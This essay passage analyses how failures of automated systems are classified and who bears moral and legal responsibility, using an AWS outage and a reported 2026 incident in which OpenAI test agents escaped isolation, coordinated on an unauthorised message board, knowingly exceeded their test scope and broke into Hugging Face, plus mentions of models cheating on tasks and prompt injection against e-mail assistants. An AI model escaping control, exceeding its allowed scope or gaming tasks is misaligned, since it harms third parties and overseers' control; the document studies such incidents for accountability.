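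Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should handle requests to each name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the latest plan, so the work continues if a copy fails.

The plan numbers here are invented to make the sequence easier to follow. The first Enactor picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts applying it, but runs into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner reaches plan 140, and a second Enactor quickly applies that plan everywhere. When the first Enactor gets to DynamoDB's main address, it does not repeat its check, so it replaces plan 140 with plan 100. The second Enactor then cleans up by deleting plans much older than its own, including plan 100, which leaves that address with no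 machines behind it. The deletion also prevents every Enactor from applying another plan, so people have to repair the records by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Both Enactors followed their instructions. Each checked that its plan was newer, applied it, and deleted only old plans. With only one Enactor running, no other copy could have applied plan 140 while it was still working on plan 100. The outage therefore meets the test for an emergent failure.

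The failure also meets the test for bad design if the whole address system is treated as one system. AWS owned the Planner and all three Enactors and designed them to work together, and it surely never meant them to leave the database without an address. AWS calls the cause a "latent defect". The fault can be narrowed to the check that each Enactor made once instead of before every change, but even that fault depends on the other Enactors, because checking once would be safe for a single Enactor running alone.

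Where a cause lies depends on how much of the machinery one counts as a single system, so the premise that it lies in one place fails. Chiodo and Müller count Knight Capital as a case of interaction inside one firm, but the AWS outage is a clearer case because no Enactor was broken on its own.

About four fifths of the fourteen-and-a-half-hour outage happened after the database was working again. AWS restored the address records by 2:25 a.m. and customers could connect by 2:40, but services did not return to normal until 2:20 p.m.

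The delay began with EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program has to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. During the DynamoDB failure, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, much as customers' programs keep a service overloaded by retrying. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart the management machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

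The recovery then caused new problems because new virtual machines started before a backlogged network program had sent them their settings. Automatic health checks therefore reported working equipment as faulty. The results alternated between failing and healthy, which overloaded the checking system and caused it to take working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off this automatic removal at 9:36.

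Without the race condition, none of the harm would have happened that night. If the later programs had recovered smoothly, customers would have lost service for about three hours instead of more than fourteen. No attacker was involved, so the third counterfactual question doesn't apply.

The outage also exposed a smaller fault in the customer-support site, which AWS had designed to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system returned invalid responses, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

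### Agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, language-model agents in the tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report. The models had reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model for internal use, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents got past the controls that should have isolated them, exploited weaknesses at both companies, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

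Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Greek news site Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* gives several of their findings. In all, 688 agents took part. One began to direct others without being programmed to do so. The agents that first communicated had mistakenly received an impossible task, and they looked for ways around the rules. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their test, but almost all of them joined in anyway.

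All three categories describe part of this, but none fits exactly. OpenAI's faulty task and inadequate isolation were bad design. The coordination came from interaction between agents, but a failure is emergent only if each program meets its own specification, and agents that knowingly left the scope of their test presumably did not meet theirs. Hugging Face was under attack, but no person chose the inputs that the agents sent it. Whether a program can be the "someone" in the definition of an adversarial input is partly a question of wording, and Hugging Face's engineers would have had to fix the same weaknesses if the intruders had been human.

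The hardest premise to defend here is that removing the decisive cause would have prevented the harm. If OpenAI had not set an impossible task, the first agents would have had less reason to look for help. But OpenAI reported that agents also cheated in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one about a protein database and one about a spreadsheet. A researcher at Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motives of AI agents, told reporters that this suggested deeper causes. Another difficult task might have led to something similar.

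Without the other agents, the attack would have been slower and perhaps impossible, though a single capable agent might still have tried. Better security at Hugging Face would have protected the company, but the agents might have gone elsewhere. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had already moved through several systems over two months.

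Removing one weakness may also achieve little because small chances add up over many attempts, as with repeated prompt injections. If each of 688 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way past a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.9%. If engineers close half the openings and each agent's chance falls to 0.5%, the overall chance is still about 97%. One success may be enough if the agents share what they find. These figures are probably too high, because agents that run the same model tend to try the same things, but agents can still use the openings that remain, like the burglar with two doors.

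Describing the decisive cause more broadly, for example as "inadequate isolation", would preserve the premise about prevention, because perfect isolation would have prevented the attack. But it would mean giving up the premise about location, because that description covers many separate weaknesses in different places.

### Other classifications of the same incidents

There are several alternatives to the three categories. The simplest, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, divides the failures of machine-learning systems into intentional ones, where an adversary tries to subvert the system, and unintentional ones, where the system produces a formally correct but unsafe result. They list 11 intentional and six unintentional kinds of failure, none of which involves several programs interacting.

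Scott and Yampolskiy classify each failure in four ways: by its consequences, its agency, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of development at which the problem entered. Agency means the degree of human intention. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have, intentional if somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if somebody meant to do harm.

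*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides failures into three groups that come from researchers at DeepMind. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

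Car makers use separate standards for different causes of failure. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are insufficient for the situation, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks. The car with the timing bug falls under ISO 26262, and the car that stopped for a plastic bag falls under ISO 21448.

The table applies each scheme to the three incidents. The entries are judgements based on the published definitions, and other readers could reasonably fill in some cells differently. The road-vehicle entries hold only by analogy.

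| Classification | False tweet | AWS outage | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad design, emergent or adversarial | Adversarial and emergent, probably also bad design | Emergent or bad design, depending on the boundary | Bad design at OpenAI, with features of the other two |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intentional, if the hackers aimed at the programs | Unintentional, though outside the scheme's subject of machine learning | Unintentional (reward hacking) |
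| Scott and Yampolskiy: consequences | Financial, for individuals and corporations | Financial, for individuals and corporations | Financial, for a corporation |
| Agency | Malicious, perhaps also negligent | Accidental or negligent | Negligent |
| Preventability | With some difficulty | With some difficulty | With some or great difficulty |
| Stage | Design | Design and testing | Development and testing |
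| Arnold and Toner | Robustness, with poor assurance | Robustness, with poor assurance | Specification and assurance |
| Road-vehicle standards | Cyberattack on the agency, insufficient function in the programs | Malfunction | Insufficient function at OpenAI, cyberattack at Hugging Face |

None of the rival classifications has a separate category for failures caused by interaction between programs. Arnold and Toner come closest, but they list complexity among the things that make accidents more likely and worse, along with speed, competition, poorly trained users and the use of one model in many places. This is reasonable, since interaction can aggravate any kind of failure. But an investigator who checks each program for a failure of robustness, specification or assurance may find nothing wrong with two booksellers' pricing rules.

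Their robustness group also combines attacks with accidents. In one invented scenario, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. The data show a huge oversupply of electricity, a power company's software shuts down several plants within seconds, and a region loses power. This closely resembles the false tweet, except that there is no attacker. Grouping the two makes sense for protecting the program that receives the data, because checking a second source would help in both cases. But an attacker who learns of the check will try to falsify the second source too, whereas an engineer's accident is unlikely to corrupt it in the same way.

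Siva Kumar and colleagues keep attacks separate and, unlike the other schemes, also ask whether the attacker violated the usual controls on access. In seven of their 11 attacks, the attacker did not. For the tweet, the answer depends on which system one means. The hackers broke into the agency's account, but the false report then reached traders as any tweet would.

Scott and Yampolskiy's 2019 scheme gives the most informative descriptions and allows several labels at once, so they can mark the 2010 flash crash as both accidental and malicious. But the scheme defines agency only in terms of human intentions, so it cannot record that hundreds of agents at OpenAI knew they were exceeding their task. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that judgements about agency and preventability are unavoidably subjective, and more dimensions leave more room for disagreement. If two people agree 80% of the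 time on each of the four dimensions, and their disagreements are independent across dimensions, they give the same complete description only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time.

The road-vehicle standards avoid the problem because they do not require anyone to choose one category. A manufacturer has to examine the same braking system for malfunctions, insufficient functions and attacks. The standards divide up the work before an accident, and the same weakness can appear in more than one analysis without causing confusion.

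### How reliably people and programs assign causes

A classification is useful only if different people apply it in roughly the same way. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, tested this on teams of language-model agents. They sorted failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of results. Human labellers who read transcripts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. If there were only two labels, equally common, people would agree half the time by guessing, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed on 94% of cases.

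That is a high score, but the labellers reached it after several rounds of discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions. People who had only read the definitions might agree less. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label is correct, since trained labellers can make the same mistake. A failure can have more than one label, so even perfect agreement would not mean each failure had one cause.

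Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The models tested are now old, so current ones may do better.

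By their definition, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Suppose one agent opens the wrong file at step 3 and another approves the result at step 8 without checking it. Correcting either step would have saved the task, but step 3 counts as the decisive mistake because it came first. This rule is useful for scoring a test because it guarantees one right answer, but choosing the earliest mistake is a convention. An engineer might prefer to fix the check at step 8, since a working check could catch many other mistakes.

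For incidents in the outside world, labellers usually have much less information than a complete transcript provides. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) used news reports and their own technical knowledge to label 41 incidents from a public database, assigning an average of 3.78 technical causes to each. Labellers who are unsure may list several candidates for one cause, so a typical failure may have fewer causes than this average.

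They marked each label as "known" or "potential", and about 51% were only potential. That total includes labels for each system's purpose, which they say reports nearly always reveal. On average, an incident had 1.20 labels for purpose, 2.43 for technology and 3.78 for causes of failure. If all the purpose labels were known, only about 39% of the others were. They also tell labellers to consult similar earlier incidents when a report lacks technical detail, which is sensible but can spread an early mistake to later cases.

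The Hugging Face investigation had far better evidence but still met serious difficulties. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set its terms, restricted it to the week of the attack, and allowed the investigators into its offices for only a few days. The investigators analysed the records with the help of AI models similar to those involved in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". An investigator who relies on such a tool may record the agents' explanation of the attack as its cause.

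According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would allow real counterfactual tests, which are impossible for the stock market of 6 May 2010 because nobody can replay it. Researchers could give the same agents a task they can complete, or prevent them from communicating, and see what changes.

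Such tests would have to compare rates, because agents don't behave identically each time. If agents left their test environment in 30 of 100 runs with an impossible task and in 5 of 100 runs with a possible one, the impossibility of the task would explain most of the behaviour. The effect of training would be harder to test, since researchers would have to train another model without the suspected cause. A model that recognises that it is being investigated may also behave better than it did in July.

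### The objection to root causes

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks it is a mistake to search for a single root cause. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that a chain of events has no natural starting point. Investigators can always ask what led to the earliest event they have found, and they tend to stop at something familiar, easy to fix or convenient to blame. Accidents can also happen when every component has worked. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control and asks why the whole system, including its managers and regulators, did not keep its behaviour within safe limits.

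The AWS outage supports her point about stopping. AWS names the race condition as the "root cause", but the race began because one Enactor experienced unusually long delays, which AWS does not explain, and because somebody had decided that one check at the start would be enough. An investigator could go on to examine how AWS reviews such decisions. AWS instead stopped at a fault its programmers could correct, which is a practical place to stop.

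AWS also planned repairs well beyond that fault. It said it would correct the race condition and add protection against wrong address plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, to test how the lease program recovers, and to slow incoming work when queues grow long. If AWS had corrected only the root cause, another database failure could have caused the same hours of delay.

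Williams and Yampolskiy similarly recommend that engineers study the properties of systems that come close to accidents instead of looking for a root cause. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts depend closely on one another and interact in complex ways. But they also discuss research on organisations that use training, spare capacity and close attention to procedures to run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. They note that even an inevitable accident matters little in practice if the system would go out of use before it happened.

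Rough categories can still help engineers during a failure, as long as they are willing to replace them. Engineers need to know where to start, and a complete account of the organisation takes months. At AWS, they identified the database's address records as the source of the trouble within 50 minutes, which was enough to begin repairing them. They did not yet need to know about the race condition or why nobody had prevented it. After 2:25 a.m., however, that first diagnosis was of little use because the failure had moved to other programs.

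Categories can also guide work before failures happen. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that Microsoft changed its development process after adopting their scheme. Its engineers now have to consider threats to a machine-learning system before releasing it, and its security staff have a standard way to classify newly discovered weaknesses. The group, which includes Microsoft employees, is reporting on its own scheme and does not say whether failures became less common. Still, the report shows that dividing failures into intentional and unintentional can change what engineers do, even if some incidents are both.

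Leveson's objection is strongest against a report that names only one cause. It has much less force if investigators apply the test for each category separately to each system involved. For the false tweet, this leads to different remedies for different organisations. The Associated Press can protect its account better, and a trading firm can make its programs wait for confirmation. The exchanges can do less, because their market-wide circuit breaker now takes effect only after a 7% fall, and a 1% limit would halt trading on many ordinary days.

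## Who is morally responsible for each kind of failure

The organisation best placed to prevent a failure from recurring is not always to blame for it. For example, stock exchanges now operate price bands because of crashes they did not cause. To deserve blame for a harm, a person must normally have helped to cause it and had enough control to act differently. They must also have known what they were doing, or have been at fault for not knowing, which philosophers call culpable ignorance. A driver who never has her brakes checked cannot excuse a crash by saying she did not know they were worn.

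With ordinary machines, control passes fairly clearly from the maker to the user. Matthias explains this with a candle in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Everyone knows how candles burn, so someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

The three versions of the braking car meet the conditions for blame to different degrees. In the version with the timing bug, the programmer helped cause the braking and could have written the code differently. She did not know that the radar reading and the camera image came from different moments, so whether she deserves blame depends on whether a careful programmer would have checked.

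In the braking wave, each manufacturer controlled its own car but not the mix of cars in the lane. What a manufacturer should have known also changes over time. After Gunter and colleagues reported their road tests in 2019, a maker of cruise controls can hardly claim that nobody could have expected a line of cars to amplify a slowdown.

The person who altered the sign meets all the conditions if they meant to make cars brake. The manufacturer may meet them too, because it built the software that misread the sign and could have read the published research on such attacks.

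### Negligence and the problem of many hands

Most blame for bad design is blame for negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. It is often hard to say who was negligent. At Knight Capital, several people made mistakes over seven years, from the untested counter to the missed server, and no single mistake would have caused the loss.

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to determine who is morally responsible for its failure. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of an automated car. Besides the driver and the manufacturer, the car may involve a supplier of digital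 systems, another company that develops the learning software, and other drivers whose journeys provide the software's data. Public agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

If these people can blame each other, they all have less reason to be careful. Suppose five people check a new program and each independently misses 10% of serious faults. Only one serious fault in 100,000 then gets past all five. If each relies on the others and starts to miss half, one in 32 gets past all five. A fivefold increase in the faults each person misses has led the group to miss about 3,000 times as many.

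Blame is harder to assign when many people contribute to a failure, but a second careless person does not make the first any less guilty. At Knight Capital, almost everyone involved could truthfully say that someone else should have caught the error, so saying it excuses none of them. But some people could have done more than others to prevent the failure. A manager who could have required a second check for every installation had more control than the technician who carried out a single installation.

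Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes cases in which a human operator was blamed when an automated system they had little control over failed. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. Her case studies show how this happens but can't establish how often.

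The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's description. The operator could have stopped watching her video at any time, so she deserves some of the blame. But blaming only her would be unfair, because Uber had designed both her task and the car's silent handover.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci support a test that helps avoid both scapegoating and excusing everyone. For each important action of a system, at least one person should understand what the system can and cannot do, know their own duty, and be able to carry it out. The operator in Tempe knew her duty, but the design made it hard to perform for hours at a time. The designers understood the braking rules but had left her to handle the emergency. A company can apply this test before an accident, when it can still change who does what.

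### Matthias's responsibility gap

At Knight, people had at least written the instructions that the router followed. Matthias argues that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
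2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. They therefore lack enough control over some of its actions.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
5. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias leaves the fourth step implicit. He adds that society is unlikely to give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated medical diagnosis.

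One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the best possible value, but can't use that proof to predict what the lift will do on a given morning. The lift learns by trial and error, so it can't work without making some errors. In an older program, an error was always a programmer's error, which somebody could find and correct.

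Matthias's argument is weakest where it infers a lack of control from unpredictability. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a crowded street can't predict whom the bricks will hit, but still knows enough to deserve blame. Similarly, the maker of the lift can foresee that a few people will wait far too long. It could add a rule, outside the part that learns, that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias anticipates part of this objection and replies that a statistic about most lifts does not rule out errors. That is true, but people can take precautions against a kind of harm without knowing when it will occur.

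*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. No user, developer or deployer has complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. But blame doesn't require complete control. A driver on an icy road doesn't completely control the car but is still to blame for driving too fast for the conditions.

### Releasing an unpredictable machine is a choice

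Even if nobody can control a machine's individual actions, somebody decided to use it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point", while many of his critics consider it the main one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the head of a car company can deserve blame for putting a car on public roads while knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour, and that the head of a safety agency can deserve blame for allowing it. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

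The philosopher Peter Königs made a similar argument in 2022. According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Königs holds that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led an autonomous system to cause harm is clearly to blame. A responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs thinks such gaps need not worry us much.

Champagne objects that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does, just as parents can't answer for the choices of their adult children. He also thinks it is contradictory to accept that a responsibility gap exists but deny that it is a problem, because responsibility is valuable and a gap means it is missing.

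His first objection applies to a kind of machine that he admits nobody has built yet. He reserves "autonomy" for something like free will, which the lift doesn't have. He also accepts that people can choose not to release such machines, or demand answers from those who do, which is close to the view he is criticising. The second objection depends too heavily on the word "gap". If lightning kills a walker, there is no gap in blame, because nobody deserved any. Whether a harm without a culprit is a problem depends on whether somebody ought to have prevented it.

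Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, take this reasoning further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either no one is to blame for the harm, or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. For them, the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), also denies the gap, but he does so because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology.

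Somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable care, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this standard leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect even if the people exposed to the risk would disagree.

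Blaming people for the release also raises what philosophers call the problem of moral luck. Suppose two companies each sell 1,000 cars with the same risky software, and one of the first company's cars kills somebody. Both companies made the same choice with the same knowledge, so if the choice is what deserves blame, both deserve it equally. Yet most people would blame the first company more. The same problem arises for drunk drivers as for makers of learning machines.

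The replies leave only a small gap in responsibility. An accident may be nobody's fault if the developer tested the system carefully, told people about the remaining risk and had good reason to think the benefits justified it. A developer who already knew about the fault has less of an excuse. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on tasks, so it could not claim surprise if the model cheated on a customer's task, even though nobody could have predicted which one.

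### Faultless responsibility

A braking wave or a price spiral can happen even when nobody involved took an unreasonable risk. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) calls such outcomes distributed moral actions, meaning good or bad results of many actions that are morally neutral on their own.

Floridi argues that ethics usually overlooks such results because it concentrates on what people intend. If Alice and Bob intentionally do different things that together cause a disaster, they didn't necessarily intend the disaster. The two booksellers intended only to set competitive prices, so if blame requires a bad intention, nobody is to blame for the book's $23 million price.

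His alternative borrows from the way computers train neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, the training program works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections that contributed to it, without asking which of them was at fault. Floridi treats a group of people and programs in a similar way:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify everyone who contributed to causing it.
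3. Hold each of them fully responsible by default.
4. Use rules, incentives or social pressure to change the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

In the third step, each member has full responsibility unless they can show that they were not involved or deserve a smaller share. A program can count as a member if it controls its own actions to some extent, interacts with others and learns. The booksellers' programs did not learn, so their owners would be the members.

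The default applied in one Dutch ruling but not in another. Dutch rules let two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the country's supreme court held all three riders in such a group fully responsible, because any of them could easily have broken it up. An earlier case, from 1931, involved a river where only three boats could moor side by side. A fourth had joined them, and the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

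The booksellers are like the cyclists, since either bookseller could have set a maximum price in minutes. The drivers in the braking wave are more like the first three boats. They can leave a longer gap, but they can't rewrite their cruise controls as the manufacturers can.

Floridi says it is reasonable to object that his scheme is unfair to people who did nothing wrong. He replies that some cases are tragic, in that people may be responsible for a harm they could not have avoided, merely because their actions helped cause it. He adds that everybody should know the rule in advance. If all three cyclists know that each will be held responsible for what the group does, each has a reason to break up the group, and the aim is to prevent harm rather than to punish anyone.

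The second answer works largely by reintroducing fault. Once the booksellers know that they will both be held responsible for absurd prices, and that a maximum price would prevent them, a seller who doesn't set one is careless in the ordinary sense. Knowing the rule doesn't help someone who could not have acted. Floridi imagines two cyclists chained together, on their way to a locksmith, when a third joins them. For such cases he suggests making responsibility proportional to each person's ability to avoid the outcome. With that change, the scheme mostly makes people responsible for correcting what they can, which is much easier to defend than blaming them for what they could not prevent.

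His wording allows both readings. He describes the members of the network as open to blame or praise, but also says that the purpose is not to blame or punish them. The scheme is hard to justify as an account of blame, because it separates responsibility from fault. But no proof of fault is needed if the scheme is an account of who must help to prevent the next failure.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary people also spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. This suggests that people might accept a scheme like Floridi's, though it doesn't show that the scheme is fair.

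The scheme is also hard to apply to a large network. Holding everyone who traded the E-mini on 6 May 2010 fully responsible for the flash crash would achieve little. Someone who sold a single contract contributed almost nothing and could not have stopped the fall, whereas the exchange could halt trading even though it was neither buying nor selling. Floridi also recognises that people who fear full responsibility may leave the network or avoid useful risks. He suggests incentives that encourage reasonable risks, much as insurance does in business.

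### Attackers and the people who leave a weakness open

An attacker who gets the result they wanted is the easiest person to blame, because they caused the harm, had control and knew what they were doing. It is less certain how much to blame them for effects they didn't intend. The hackers who posted the false report about the White House meant to deceive people. If they never thought about trading programs, they are less to blame for the fall in share prices than for the panic among readers, unless they should have expected the fall too.

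An attacker's guilt doesn't excuse the company whose system was attacked. If a landlord knows a building's front-door lock is broken and leaves it for months, a burglar who walks in is fully to blame for the theft, but the tenants can still blame the landlord for negligence. Similarly, a company deserves some blame for a successful attack if it knew about the weakness, could have fixed it at a reasonable cost and had reason to expect that someone would try to exploit it. A company that could not have known about the weakness has a much better excuse.

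Prompt injection makes responsibility harder to assign, because there may never be a complete defence against it. It makes no sense to blame a company for failing to do what nobody can do. But the company still decides whether to use a language model for the task, which powers to give it and what to tell its customers about the risk.

Suppose two firms use the same assistant to read e-mail. The first lets it pay invoices, while the second lets it only prepare payments for an employee to approve. If each receives 1,000 hostile messages a year and 0.5% of them succeed, each should expect about five successful attacks a year. The first firm may lose money each time. Neither firm could have made the model immune, but the first deserves more blame because it let the assistant make payments when it could have predicted the attacks from published success rates. The second firm may still deserve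 some blame if it gives its employee more requests than anyone could read properly.

Because no defence is complete, people are to blame for choosing to rely on a system with this weakness, rather than for the weakness itself. That choice can be justified if the benefits are large and the people exposed to the risk have agreed to it. It is harder to justify when the victims are outsiders, such as job applicants who lose a place to someone who hid text in their CV.

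When the attackers are programs, there may be no person who intended the attack. No one at OpenAI appears to have wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. The case for blaming the company is therefore one of negligence, and it depends mainly on whether OpenAI should have expected agents with reduced safeguards to escape their test environment.

### Blame, explanation, compensation and prevention

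Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps comes from using one word for several things. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can have a gap of its own:

- **Culpability** is deserving blame for wrongdoing. Matthias's argument is mainly about this kind.
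- **Moral accountability** is a person's duty to explain their reasons and actions to others. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient what it is based on.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to the public. When a government automates welfare decisions, much of the discretion passes from case workers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors that the public cannot question.
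- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A manager may sincerely believe that a product's side effects are not her concern. Soldiers with a new weapon may know their obligations perfectly well but lack the training to meet them.

For failures of automated systems, it is useful to treat both kinds of accountability as one duty to explain, and to add a duty to compensate victims. The table shows where blame and the three duties might fall for the braking car. Its entries are moral judgements and do not describe the law.

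| Version | Blame | Explanation | Compensation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing bug | Whoever released the code without reasonable checks | The manufacturer, which has the code and the records | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Braking wave | Perhaps nobody, or manufacturers that ignored published tests | All the manufacturers, since each has only part of the record | The manufacturers together, or a shared fund | The manufacturers and the regulator |
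| Altered sign | The person who altered it, and the manufacturer if it ignored a weakness it could have reduced | The manufacturer | The attacker, or someone else if the attacker is unknown or cannot pay | The manufacturer and the road authority |

Blame varies most between the three versions because it depends on what people knew and intended. The duty to explain varies less because it falls on whoever has the evidence, even if they did nothing wrong. That duty is hardest to meet after a braking wave, when no single company can reconstruct what happened. The duty to prevent a repeat falls on whoever can change something, which can include a road authority that had nothing to do with the sticker.

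Compensation can be separate from blame. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, for victims whose claims would probably fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm. After a car crash, such a fund would help the victim, but it would not explain the crash or make another less likely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may find it easier to pay than to change its behaviour.

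The duties can also conflict, because people who expect blame often know the most about what happened and have a reason to say as little as possible. The technician who missed Knight's eighth server could probably have explained better than anyone how it happened, but had a lot to lose by doing so.

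## Who is legally liable for each kind of failure

A court can order a company to compensate an accident victim without deciding that anyone deserves moral blame. The outcome depends on which legal rule covers the harm and what the victim has to prove under it. Most claims rest on negligence, which requires the victim to show that somebody was careless, or on strict liability, which doesn't.

In a negligence case, the claimant (the person who sues) has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed in that duty, and so caused the loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

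*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a carmaker could have found the timing bug with a test costing $100,000, and the bug had a 1% chance of causing injuries worth $30 million. The expected loss was $300,000, so skipping the test was negligent. If the chance had been 0.1%, the expected loss would have been $30,000 and skipping the test would have been reasonable. Courts rarely know *P*, so they usually rely on evidence of what other careful companies do.

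Companies that sell defective products are strictly liable, so the dispute is about the product rather than the company's behaviour. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, describes three kinds of defect in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many US state courts follow at least in part. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked brake pipe in one car out of a thousand. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

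Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict, since it applies even if the maker took every possible care. The rules on design defects and inadequate warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, which brings back much of the negligence test. Some states, including California, also let a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

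### Coding errors and trained faults as product defects

A coding error fits two of these definitions. The code departs from its specification, like a manufacturing defect, but every car has the same code, as with a design defect. Claimants would generally prefer to call it a manufacturing defect because then they need not propose a better design. The label matters little for a simple bug, since the corrected code is an obvious better design. Knight Capital's eighth server is closer to a true manufacturing defect because it lacked the intended code, which the other seven servers had.

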